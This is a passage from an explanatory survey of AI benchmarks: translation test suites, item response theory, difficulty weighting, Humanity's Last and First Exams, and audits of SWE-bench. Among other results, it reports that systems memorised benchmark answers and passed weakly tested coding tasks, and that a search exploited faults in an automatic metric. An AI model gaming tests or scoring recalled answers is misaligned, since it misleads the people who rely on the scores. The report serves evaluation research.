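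The gender suite shows how an average can hide bias. Its texts are 1,000 product reviews in which the English gives no clue to the writer's gender, but Russian and Serbian grammar often requires the translation to mark it. Seven systems per language were balanced between masculine and feminine forms overall, but even these favored masculine forms for some products and feminine forms for others.

Some systems ranked very differently on the suites and on the main test. From English into Russian, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the main human ranking but 13th on the Reddit posts, while GemTrans came 12th in the main ranking and second on the posts. Part of this difference comes from the automatic measure used to score the Reddit suite. The suite's makers found that this measure sometimes rewarded a system for copying a stretched word such as "mooooorreeee" instead of translating it. Even so, the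 suites give some reason to doubt that one number can describe how hard a text is, because a system can handle one kind of difficulty, such as slang, well and another, such as legal terms, badly.

### Difficult texts and reliable rankings

Xu and colleagues also tested whether difficult texts rank systems better than random ones. They had a language model list about 3,200 topics, then searched for the topics that current systems translate worst. At each step, their program either tried a new topic or returned to the one that looked hardest so far. It used Google to find a short text on that topic, had three systems translate the text into four languages, and scored the results automatically. After 4,500 steps, or fewer than two texts per topic on average, it had found topics almost as hard as the hardest of all.

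Compared with a random selection, the difficult texts produced larger differences between systems' average scores, gave stronger statistical evidence for those differences, and came closer to the ranking on the full collection. This confirmed an earlier finding by Zouhar and colleagues. Difficult texts can therefore reproduce a ranking with fewer examples, at least when an automatic judge does the scoring. This doesn't show that the ranking is right for any particular group of users, because the standard of comparison was the researchers' own collection.

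The search also shows that a test can become too narrow when difficulty is the only aim. The five hardest topics all came from law and criminal justice: the difference between prison and jail, leasehold estates, reversions (a form of property right), removal jurisdiction and victim impact statements. Researchers would learn a lot from a test made of these about how systems translate legal vocabulary, but very little about how they translate novels or recipes.

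A search of this kind can also exploit faults in the scoring. When Xu and colleagues guided it with a different automatic measure, MetricX, difficulty measured by MetricX rose from 17.3 to 20.1 during the search, while difficulty measured by the Gemini-based judge fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The program was finding texts whose translations received low MetricX scores, whether or not the translations were bad. Averaging the two measures largely prevented this.

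### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, the method behind AdvScore, helps explain why harder texts can separate good systems. Its simplest form drops the term for an item's discrimination, so the chance of success depends only on the system's ability a minus the item's difficulty d:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d))).

This is the logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Because researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together, an item's estimated difficulty depends less on how good the sampled systems were than a plain failure rate does.

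Two strong systems with abilities of 4 and 4.5 would succeed 98.2% and 98.9% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, and detecting that 0.7-point gap would require a very large test. On an item of difficulty 4, they would succeed 50% and 62.2% of the time, a gap of more than 12 points.

In this model, an item gives p(1 − p) units of information about a system's ability, where p is the system's chance of success on the item. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success and about 0.02 at 98%, so one item at the right level gives as much information as about 13 that are far too easy. The formula is symmetrical, so an item with a 2% chance of success gives as little information as one with a 98% chance. A test maker who wants to rank systems should therefore look for items that those systems pass about half the time, rather than the hardest items.

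An important limitation of the model is its assumption that the more able system has the better chance on every item, easy or hard. If that were exactly true, the choice of items could widen or narrow the gap between two systems but could reverse their order only by chance. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 25 benchmarks. In item-by-item comparisons of two systems, the one with the lower overall score did better in 4% to 26% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Some of these cases are luck, because each system had only a few attempts at most items, but systems can also have different strengths.

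### Two models that change places

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A succeeds on 98% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, and model B on 94% and 60%. If 5% of the items in real use are hard, their overall scores are

A: 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1%

B: 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 60 = 92.3%.

Suppose system A scores 98 on easy items and 40 on hard ones, while system B scores 94 and 60. If h is the share of hard items in a test, A scores 98 − 58h overall and B scores 94 − 34h. A leads by 2.8 points when 5% of the items are hard, and B leads by 20 points when all of them are. The two scores are equal when 24h = 4, so B leads when more than one item in six is hard.

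Sun and colleagues derive a general limit on this kind of distortion. They treat a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty: each of its n items sits somewhere on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and carries a weight of 1/n. Real use has its own distribution over the same scale, which they call the target. A system's score is its average success rate under whichever distribution applies. Their result is

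|gap on the test − gap on the target| ≤ L × W.

L is the most that the gap between the two systems can change per unit of difficulty. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand spread along the scale, W is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn the first pile into the second.

The proof starts with a single grain of the test's sand. If the grain moves a distance x to its place in the target, the gap between the systems can differ by at most L times x between the two places. Averaging over all the grains gives a limit of L times the average distance moved, and the limit is tightest when the sand is moved in the way that makes this average smallest.

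In the example of A and B, suppose the easy items are at 0, the hard ones are at 1, and B's lead rises linearly from −4 points to 20 between them, so L is 24 points. Turning a test of only hard items into a target with 5% hard items means moving 95% of the weight from 1 to 0, so W is 0.95. The limit is 24 × 0.95 = 22.8 points. B's lead is 20 points on the test and −2.8 on the target, so the actual distortion is also 22.8 points.

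A test therefore ranks two systems correctly whenever the true gap between them is larger than L × W. A finite number of attempts also adds random error. More attempts reduce this error but not the mismatch, so repeating a badly matched test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

The limit is harder to apply to real benchmarks because L and the target distribution are usually unknown. Sun and colleagues suggest weighting all difficulty levels equally when the target is unknown. They prove that this is the only weighting under which the measured gap can never fall below the average gap over the whole scale, wherever on the scale the systems differ. Equal weighting is a reasonable neutral choice, but it can still pick the wrong system for a given user. With equal weight on easy and hard items, B would beat A by 77% to 69%, even though A is better for anyone who has only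 5% hard items in their work.

### Mismatch and gaps in 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks for mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other subjects, though not translation. For most benchmarks, they used 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They then measured how far each benchmark's spread of difficulty was from an even one. Ten benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10. The largest was 0.178, for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and the smallest was 0.036, for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

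These distances show that many benchmarks give some levels of difficulty much more weight than others. The benchmarks may still match real use, where difficulty is rarely spread evenly. The distances also depend on each benchmark's scale, which runs from its easiest item to its hardest, so a single exceptionally hard item would push the others towards the easy end and make the spread look less even.

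A second measure is the largest gap, the longest stretch of the difficulty scale that contains no items. Suppose training improves a model only on items within a certain band of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that if the band is no wider than the largest gap, in the worst case no statistical test can detect the improvement, however often one runs the benchmark. This is because the whole band may lie inside the gap, so that the model's scores before and after training are the same on every item. If the band is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement.

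Eight of the 25 benchmarks, most of them small, had a gap of at least a tenth of the scale. A set of 40 questions from a 2023 American school mathematics competition had a gap of 0.217, and the 30 questions from a harder 2024 competition had a gap of 0.179. HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, had a gap of 0.165, so small size does not fully explain the gaps.

How much this matters depends on how narrow real improvements are. If the simple form of item response theory were exactly right, a gain in ability would raise the chance of success on every item, so the benchmark could detect it despite any gaps. The theorem covers the opposite extreme, an improvement that affects only items within a certain range of difficulty. Real improvements probably fall in between. The measure also misses saturation, because its scale ends at the benchmark's hardest item. A saturated benchmark can have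 no large gaps and still fail to detect any progress beyond that item.

Sun and colleagues propose a fix for each fault. To fill gaps, they have a language model rewrite existing questions until one has the difficulty they need, and human experts then check it. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21–39%.

To correct a mismatch, they remove items until the rest roughly match the target distribution. They tried this on eight mathematics benchmarks, aiming for an even spread, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The experiment measured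 only how well the benchmarks agreed with one another, so it could not show whether they agreed better with real use.

### What targeting buys, and how to correct for it

Despite these distortions, there is a good statistical reason to include many hard items in a test. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 5% of real items are hard, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of them. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on those 50 is about 7 points, which is too large to detect most differences between systems. With 1,000 hard items, it is 1.6 points. Random sampling would require about 20,000 items to yield that many hard ones.

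A test can have much of both advantages if its makers know how common each kind of item is in use. They include more hard items than occur naturally, work out the accuracy on each kind separately, and then combine the results in the true proportions:

overall accuracy = (share of easy items × accuracy on easy items) + (share of hard items × accuracy on hard items).

For models A and B above, three ways of spending 1,000 items compare as follows.

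| Sample | Standard error on hard items, at 50% accuracy | Standard error of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random items | 7.1 points | 0.7 points for A, 0.8 for B |
| 1,000 hard items | 1.6 points | No estimate possible |
| 500 easy and 500 hard, reweighted | 2.2 points | 0.6 points for A, 1.0 for B |

The mixed sample estimates the overall score about as precisely as a random one, and performance on hard items about three times as precisely.

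*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) applies weighting by difficulty to the benchmark for an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's developers test it constantly, and one run of the 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. She and Lin used earlier runs to sort the questions by difficulty and divide them into groups of roughly equal size. They then picked one typical question from each group and weighted it by the group's share of the benchmark.

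A version of this method that also used item response theory to fill in the missing answers estimated the full score from 200 questions with an average error of 1.40 points, compared with 1.79 for a random selection. A more complex method, which chose each question based on the answers so far, reduced the error to 1.03 points, but she and Lin deployed the fixed selection because it was simpler to run. Their weights restore the proportions of the full benchmark, which may not match those of the questions users ask.

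Reweighting requires knowing what share of the work is hard. If that share is known only to be between 5% and 25%, either A or B could be the better choice, because their ranking reverses when one item in six is hard. The separate scores are still worth publishing, because users can estimate the share of hard items in their own work and see whether it is above or below one in six.

Difficulty may also be the wrong way to divide the items. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) instead grouped the questions in 19 benchmarks by how similarly a model responded to them, then removed questions from overrepresented groups. The models' accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which has questions about medical research. A score like PubMedQA's depends on a mix of subjects that the benchmark's makers may never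 have chosen deliberately, and correcting the shares of easy and hard items would not necessarily correct that mix.

Weighting can't correct for a kind of item that the test leaves out. If 5% of real use consists of texts in a dialect that the test doesn't contain, a system's accuracy on those texts could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall score is uncertain by 5 points, which is more than A's lead over B.

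The WMT 2025 speech texts have this problem in an unusual form. The program kept the hardest tenth of the excerpts, so the share of hard texts is known, but the other nine tenths are missing from the test, so the published scores cannot show how well the systems would have translated the original collection. The organisers could have found out by having annotators judge a small random sample of the discarded excerpts.

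## Two general exams: Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam

The WMT organisers chose difficult texts without running the competing systems on them. Two general exams for language models were instead built by testing draft questions on models and keeping questions that the models got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, has questions at the limit of human expertise. Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, has questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

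Humanity's Last Exam rejected a question if the leading models could answer it. In Humanity's First Exam, a question qualified if any one of five models got it wrong even once in four tries. Requiring all the models to fail tends to let in questions with wrong answer keys, because no model can get those right, while accepting a single wrong answer tends to let in questions that a model got wrong by chance.

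### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because older exams had become too easy for models. By then, models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper.

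Scale Labs puts the number of question writers at nearly 1,000, from over 500 institutions in 50 countries. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how a question got in:

1. The writer submitted a question with a short answer that a grader can check, and a program tried it on several leading models. If they answered correctly, it rejected the question. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models.
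2. Reviewers with graduate training commented on the surviving questions, and the writers revised them.
3. The organisers and expert reviewers decided which to accept. Scale AI gives the number at first release as 3,000.
4. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report faults, and settled on a final set of 2,500. They also hold back a private set, to check whether models have merely learned the public questions.

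Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About 14% of the questions include an image and 24% are multiple choice.

OpenAI's o1 had the best score at the exam's release, 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Phan and colleagues say the low scores were partly by design, since the filter had removed questions that the models of the time could answer. Scores were still above zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so it may later correctly answer a question it missed during filtering. For the same reason, Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small gains near zero.

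Scores then rose quickly. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported 26% for OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web before it answers. In January 2026, an article from the University of Sydney (2026) listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 38.3%, GPT-5 at 25.3% and Grok 4 at 24.5%. Live Science later reported 48.4% for Gemini 3, and systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* lists Claude Fable 5 at about 53% in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

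These figures aren't directly comparable, because a model with tools can look up facts, run calculations and perhaps find discussions of the exam's public questions. Still, the rise from 8% to 74% in under two years is far too large for tools alone to explain, and by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored more than four times as high as o1.

It is harder to say how much of this progress the exam itself caused. The University of Sydney article argues that the exam had become a target to optimise against, and that models had only got better at the kinds of questions it contains. That now looks too dismissive, at least for mathematics, the exam's largest subject, because models have since contributed to new research in the field, including a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. But that research can't reasonably be credited to the exam, and the same general advances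 probably raised the exam scores too.

### How the filter collects wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as failing, so the question looks very hard and passes the filter.

This effect can be strong. In the first step, 13,000 of 70,000 attempts got through, or fewer than one in five. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and that no model happened to give the same wrong answer. All 2,100 of these would get through, making up 16% of the 13,000. The filter would have raised the share of faulty questions more than fivefold, even if no one had written carelessly. Ambiguous questions get through more easily for the same reason, and a writer who revises a question until the models fail may make it ambiguous without noticing.

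Human reviewers then have to catch the faulty questions that the filter has collected. This is hard when the subject is so specialised that few people can check the answer. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. FutureHouse partly blamed the review instructions, which did not require reviewers to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

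The exam's makers only partly reproduced this finding. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the exam's answers to about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and to 15.4% of the public set as a whole. They point out that other well-known benchmarks have similar rates. Disagreement does not prove error, because experts make mistakes too and some questions at the edge of a field have no settled answer, but even the lower rate is large enough to matter.

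Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. Suppose that all of those 15.4% of answers are wrong and that models never match a wrong key. A perfect model would then score 84.6%. Of the 25.8 points that Claude Fable 5.2 missed, 15.4 would come from errors in the key and only 10.4 from the model's own mistakes. In 2025, when models missed more than 90% of the questions, errors in the key would have accounted for only about a sixth of the misses. A benchmark like this can therefore show that models are weak but, a year or two later, be too flawed to show which of two strong models is better. A score well above 85% would be slightly suspicious, since a model could reach it only by reproducing wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

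The makers responded with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, adopted it in October 2026 in place of the original exam. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, 500 questions test reasoning and 500 test knowledge, and a model gets one attempt at each question, without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. This score can't be compared directly with the 74.2% above, because the model, the questions and the access to tools all differ.

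Refining a test this way should make its scores more trustworthy, but it risks correcting errors selectively. If checkers use strong models to find suspect questions, for example by flagging those where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, they will look hardest at the questions those models were marked wrong on. They will then correct the errors that lowered the models' scores and leave in place any wrong keys that match the models' answers.

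### Easy questions that embarrass models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, started from widely shared social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. The mistakes fell into five broad areas: logic, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. A pilot set of 500 prompts showed that these areas were too coarse, because one prompt often needed several skills. The researchers therefore labelled the skills each prompt needed and grouped them into 23 narrower abilities.

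They then wrote new prompts, called seeds, each meant to test a single ability. In May and June 2026 they ran the candidate prompts on a calibration panel of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model tried each prompt four times, and they kept only prompts that got at least one wrong answer.

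A seed also had to meet three of what Kelly and colleagues call "virality criteria". The task and the mistake had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to solve the task with common sense or by looking, and a leading model's failure had to seem absurd. 321 seeds met every condition.

The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts, covering 20 of the 23 abilities. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The families are spread unevenly across abilities, with 13 on following constraints, such as a ban on a certain word, but only three on basic arithmetic and two on cause and effect. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 79 families include images and 57 are text only. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private to limit contamination.

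Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that each seed in the final set was answered correctly by at least three of four human raters, and that the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%. If that average covers the final set, more than a third of the seeds had one rater who answered incorrectly. The best models were more accurate than the raters, scoring 96% to 98% on a single try. Their errors are therefore notable because they occur on tasks where nobody expects a system with their other abilities to fail, not because they are more frequent than people's.

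### Right once and right every time

The exam's main score depends on the difference between two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

For a model that is right 97% of the time, pass@4 is 1 − 0.03⁴, or 99.9999%, and pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. Pass@4 suits a task where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as a computer-checked proof, while pass^4 suits a task that a model does repeatedly with nobody checking.

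Family pass^4 extends the stricter measure to variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts at each, for a total of 16 correct answers. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between this score and the more lenient family pass@4 the Family Reliability Gap.

DeepMind sampled each prompt six times. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six attempts is to take every possible set of four and calculate the share in which all four answers are right. If five of the six answers are right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets exclude the wrong one, so the prompt gets one-third credit. The published scores are consistent with this method because they don't correspond to whole numbers of families. For example, 92.4% of 136 is 125.7.

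Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, without web search or code. The top five all had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. These are some of the individual results, as Faisal gives them:

| Model | Right on a single try | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96–98% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 73.7% |
| Lowest of the 18 | not given | 18.6% |

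Claude Fable 5.2's scores on the two exams are nearly equal but measure different things. Its 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam is the share of very hard questions it answered correctly in one attempt, and its 73.7% on Humanity's First Exam is the share of families of very easy questions it answered without a mistake.

The strict rule makes small error rates look large, and some press coverage has confused the failure rate on whole families with the failure rate on single questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong. That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fails about one in thirteen whole families, but it answers a single question wrong about once in 45 tries.

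Comparing the two columns also shows how the errors are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random across all prompts, its chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It scored 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families, while it gets most of the others right every time. Gemini 4 Carbon shows the same pattern. Random errors at a rate of 2% to 4% would give it a score between 52% and 72%, but it scored 80.5%. The weaknesses are real but partial, because on some tasks these models succeed only some of the time.

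Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Mistakes about position, direction or the path of a line made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. This is partly because 58% of the prompts contain an image. But if the visual mistakes all came from those prompts, models got prompts with images wrong about twice as often as the others. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text, as one would expect if the model misreads the picture at the start and then reasons correctly from the wrong facts.

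### When chance looks like weakness

A model that errs now and then on everything will sooner or later err on any given question. This is a problem for a filter that accepts one error as enough. Suppose that the five models on the panel have no particular weakness, and that each gets any question wrong 3% of the time at random. With four tries per model, there are 20 chances for an error, and the probability of at least one is

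1 − 0.97²⁰ = 45.6%.

Nearly half of all candidate questions would pass the filter, and the makers would have a collection of unrelated failures caused by chance.

Real candidate questions are presumably a mixture of ones that expose a true weakness and ones that models fail only by chance. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, of which 100 touch on a true weakness that makes each model fail 30% of the time, while each model fails the other 900 at random 3% of the time. Nearly all of the 100 would be selected, along with about 410 of the 900, so four in five of the selected questions would be chance failures.

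Running the models again separates ordinary questions from those that expose a true weakness. On 20 fresh attempts, an ordinary question has a 2.1% chance of producing three or more errors, while one that exposes a true weakness has a 96% chance. Keeping only questions with at least three new errors would leave about 9 ordinary questions and 96 that expose a weakness. The team can't use the first run for this because it already used those errors to choose the questions.

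New variants help show whether a model lacks the skill a question was meant to test or is failing because of a detail in that question. A model may fail on every fresh run because of one odd phrase or one blurred corner of a picture. If it succeeds when the objects or the wording change, that detail caused the failure. Researchers can compare the error rate on the seeds, which were included only if they produced an error, with the error rate on their variants. If the variants are much easier, the selection has picked up failures caused by accidental details.

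The First Exam partly includes both kinds of check. Its final scores come from new attempts, mostly by newer models than those on the panel, so a question that got in by chance does not unfairly lower any model's score. Such questions are simply easy, and they dilute the exam and make models look more reliable than they would on a set of true weaknesses. The bunching of errors suggests that this has happened, at least for the best models, which have no trouble with most of the families. But some of those families may reflect weaknesses of the panel that later models no longer have, or weaknesses of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model that probably made more than its share of the errors.

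The makeup of the panel may also have affected the ranking, so a weaker form of Bowman's critique of adversarial test sets applies here. Two of the five panel models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the filter had twice as many chances to pick up weaknesses specific to Google's or Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models took the first two places. If newer models share some faults with their predecessors, the selection gave OpenAI a small advantage, and its lead on Google's own exam is less striking than Rojas suggests. The unfiltered variants reduce this effect, which is unlikely to explain the whole 12-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. But it could easily decide the order of two models a few points apart, since with 136 families the standard error of a score near 90% is already about 2.5 points.

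### From exam scores to work

Phan and colleagues write that a high score on the Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions, which have a known answer that someone can check, but would not by itself show that a model can do research independently. Much professional work resembles the exam even less than research does. The University of Sydney article notes that the exam is a poor measure of how well a model writes or deals with customers, because so much of it is mathematics. The article recommends tests built from actual work products, such as OpenAI's GDPval, which uses project documents and data analyses.

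The case for the First Exam's relevance is more direct. Kelly and colleagues argue that companies can give a model automated or critical tasks only if they trust it to complete them every time, and that people can't form sensible expectations of a model that solves one task and fails a near-identical one. If each step of a job succeeds 97% of the time and one failure ruins the job, a 23-step job fails more often than not, which supports their argument.

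However, that calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them, and the exam's results contradict the first assumption. If a model's mistakes cluster in certain kinds of tasks, it may run for hundreds of steps without trouble on a job that avoids them, but fail almost at once on a job that requires counting objects in photographs. Many real systems also let a model check its work with tools, which the exam prohibits so that scores reflect the model alone.

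The score is hard to translate into an error rate at work because Kelly and colleagues chose mistakes that were surprising, not necessarily common or serious. The visual failures matter for reading gauges or floor plans, but someone who uses a model to answer letters will rarely encounter them. For that person, a score dominated by image errors could rank the models in the wrong order.

DeepMind plans to renew the exam with questions from the public. A competition open until 15 December 2026 offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This should keep the exam difficult, but it again selects questions because models failed them, so researchers will need to rerun the models and test variants of each question before treating the failures as weaknesses.

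The exam's procedure may transfer to the workplace better than its scores. A company could take a few dozen of its own routine tasks, write three variants of each, and test a model on each variant several times. Because the company would choose tasks by how often they come up, not because a model had failed them, the results would estimate how reliably the model would handle the company's own work.

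## Coding agents: from SWE-bench to code a maintainer would merge

Open-source software projects keep public records of the bugs users report and the changes that fix them. Since 2023, researchers have turned these records into tests for coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. Each time agents did well on one of these tests, someone found a flaw in it and built a new test to correct the flaw.

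### How a bug report becomes a test item

Many of these projects are on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. A project's code and its history form a repository. A user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an issue, and a programmer proposes a change in a pull request. The maintainers, who run the project, then decide whether to merge the change into the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, made test items from this material in three steps:

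1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular repositories written in Python.
2. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.
3. They ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept an item only if at least one test failed before it and passed after it. This left 2,294 items.

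A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, which specifies the lines to add and remove. It solves the item if the patch makes the failing tests pass and the other tests still pass.

HumanEval and other earlier coding tests mostly consisted of self-contained problems that a few lines could solve. In SWE-bench, the repositories average 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changed an average of 33 lines. Jimenez and colleagues chose this kind of work because they expected it to be hard, but they did not select problems because models had failed them, so the items were not tied to a particular model's mistakes.

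The best model of 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench items. The models of the time could not read a whole repository, so a search program chose which files to show them, and it often missed the right ones. When Claude 2 received exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, it solved 4.8%. When it received little more than the lines the human had edited, it solved 5.9%. Giving it more search results lowered its score, even though the results then included the right files more often. Models therefore did worse with long inputs, but they also usually failed to write the fix when they were shown where it belonged.

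### Better tools and more training data

Jimenez and colleagues published a training set of 19,000 issues and fixes from 37 other repositories and used it to train SWE-Llama, an open model that solved only 0.70% of the test. Other researchers worked on the tools. *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) lists two early systems: SWE-agent, which gives a model a special interface to the computer, and MAGIS, which divides planning and coding among several agents. Researchers also trained smaller models for the same task, as in *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024).

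SWE-agent's tools address the trouble models had with long inputs. They include a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks for simple mistakes, and a search command (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The choice of tools can change a score considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% of the later Verified version with one set and 70.2% with another, while GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2%.

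By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. Tools alone can't explain a rise of that size, so most of it probably came from better models. SWE-bench plausibly encouraged work on those models by giving developers a shared measure and a method of collecting training data, but coding agents were also becoming valuable products, which would have attracted investment even without the benchmark.

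### SWE-bench Verified: fairer and narrower

Some SWE-bench items were unfair because their tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, the issue was too vague to act on, or a test failed because of how the computer was set up. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 items, with three engineers independently checking each one. 500 items that passed became SWE-bench Verified, which model developers soon used as a standard measure of coding ability.

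The review made the test fairer, but it still covers only a small part of a programmer's work. Brand and Denain report that nearly half of its items come from one project, the web framework Django, and that half date from 2020 or earlier. About 87% are bug fixes. The reviewers estimated that 39% of the tasks would each take an experienced engineer who knew the code under 15 minutes, and another 52% under an hour. These estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain point out that removing unclear issues also removed a normal part of the job, working out what someone wants.

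They examined 40 of the 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved and found faults in 14. From this, they estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's items were still invalid.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the items. In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one test for the program pylint imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix fails if it gives that function another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One item for the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because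 the original pull request fixed all three.

About 82 of the 500 items (16%) are faulty. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. A model with that score fails about 95 items, so if it failed all 82 faulty ones, they would account for most of its failures. Faulty items matter more as models improve, as do the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam.

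Contamination can push scores above that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the issue did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each item for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some fixes. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave the text of one issue and its exact fix from only the item's ID number. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for contamination by comparing results on items from before and after that year, and found little difference for most models. But those models solved so few items that the comparison could show little, and later models were trained on newer copies of the same public repositories.

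OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, arguing that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training. The audit found that models remembered some of the answers, but it did not measure how many points this added, so it does not establish that recent gains came mostly from memory. The faulty tests were reason enough to stop using the benchmark to compare the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

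OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks from a wider set of repositories. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Engineers marked 34.1% as broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault they named most often was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. About 25% had other faults, mostly ones that should make a correct solution fail, so a fair maximum would be near 75%. A score of 80.3% therefore suggests that models passed some tasks by guessing or remembering requirements missing from the instructions.

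Private code avoids much of the risk of contamination. In September 2026, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* presented ten tasks from companies' unpublished codebases. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few to cover much of commercial programming, so the lower score is weak evidence of how much contamination had raised scores on other benchmarks.

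### Would the maintainer merge it?

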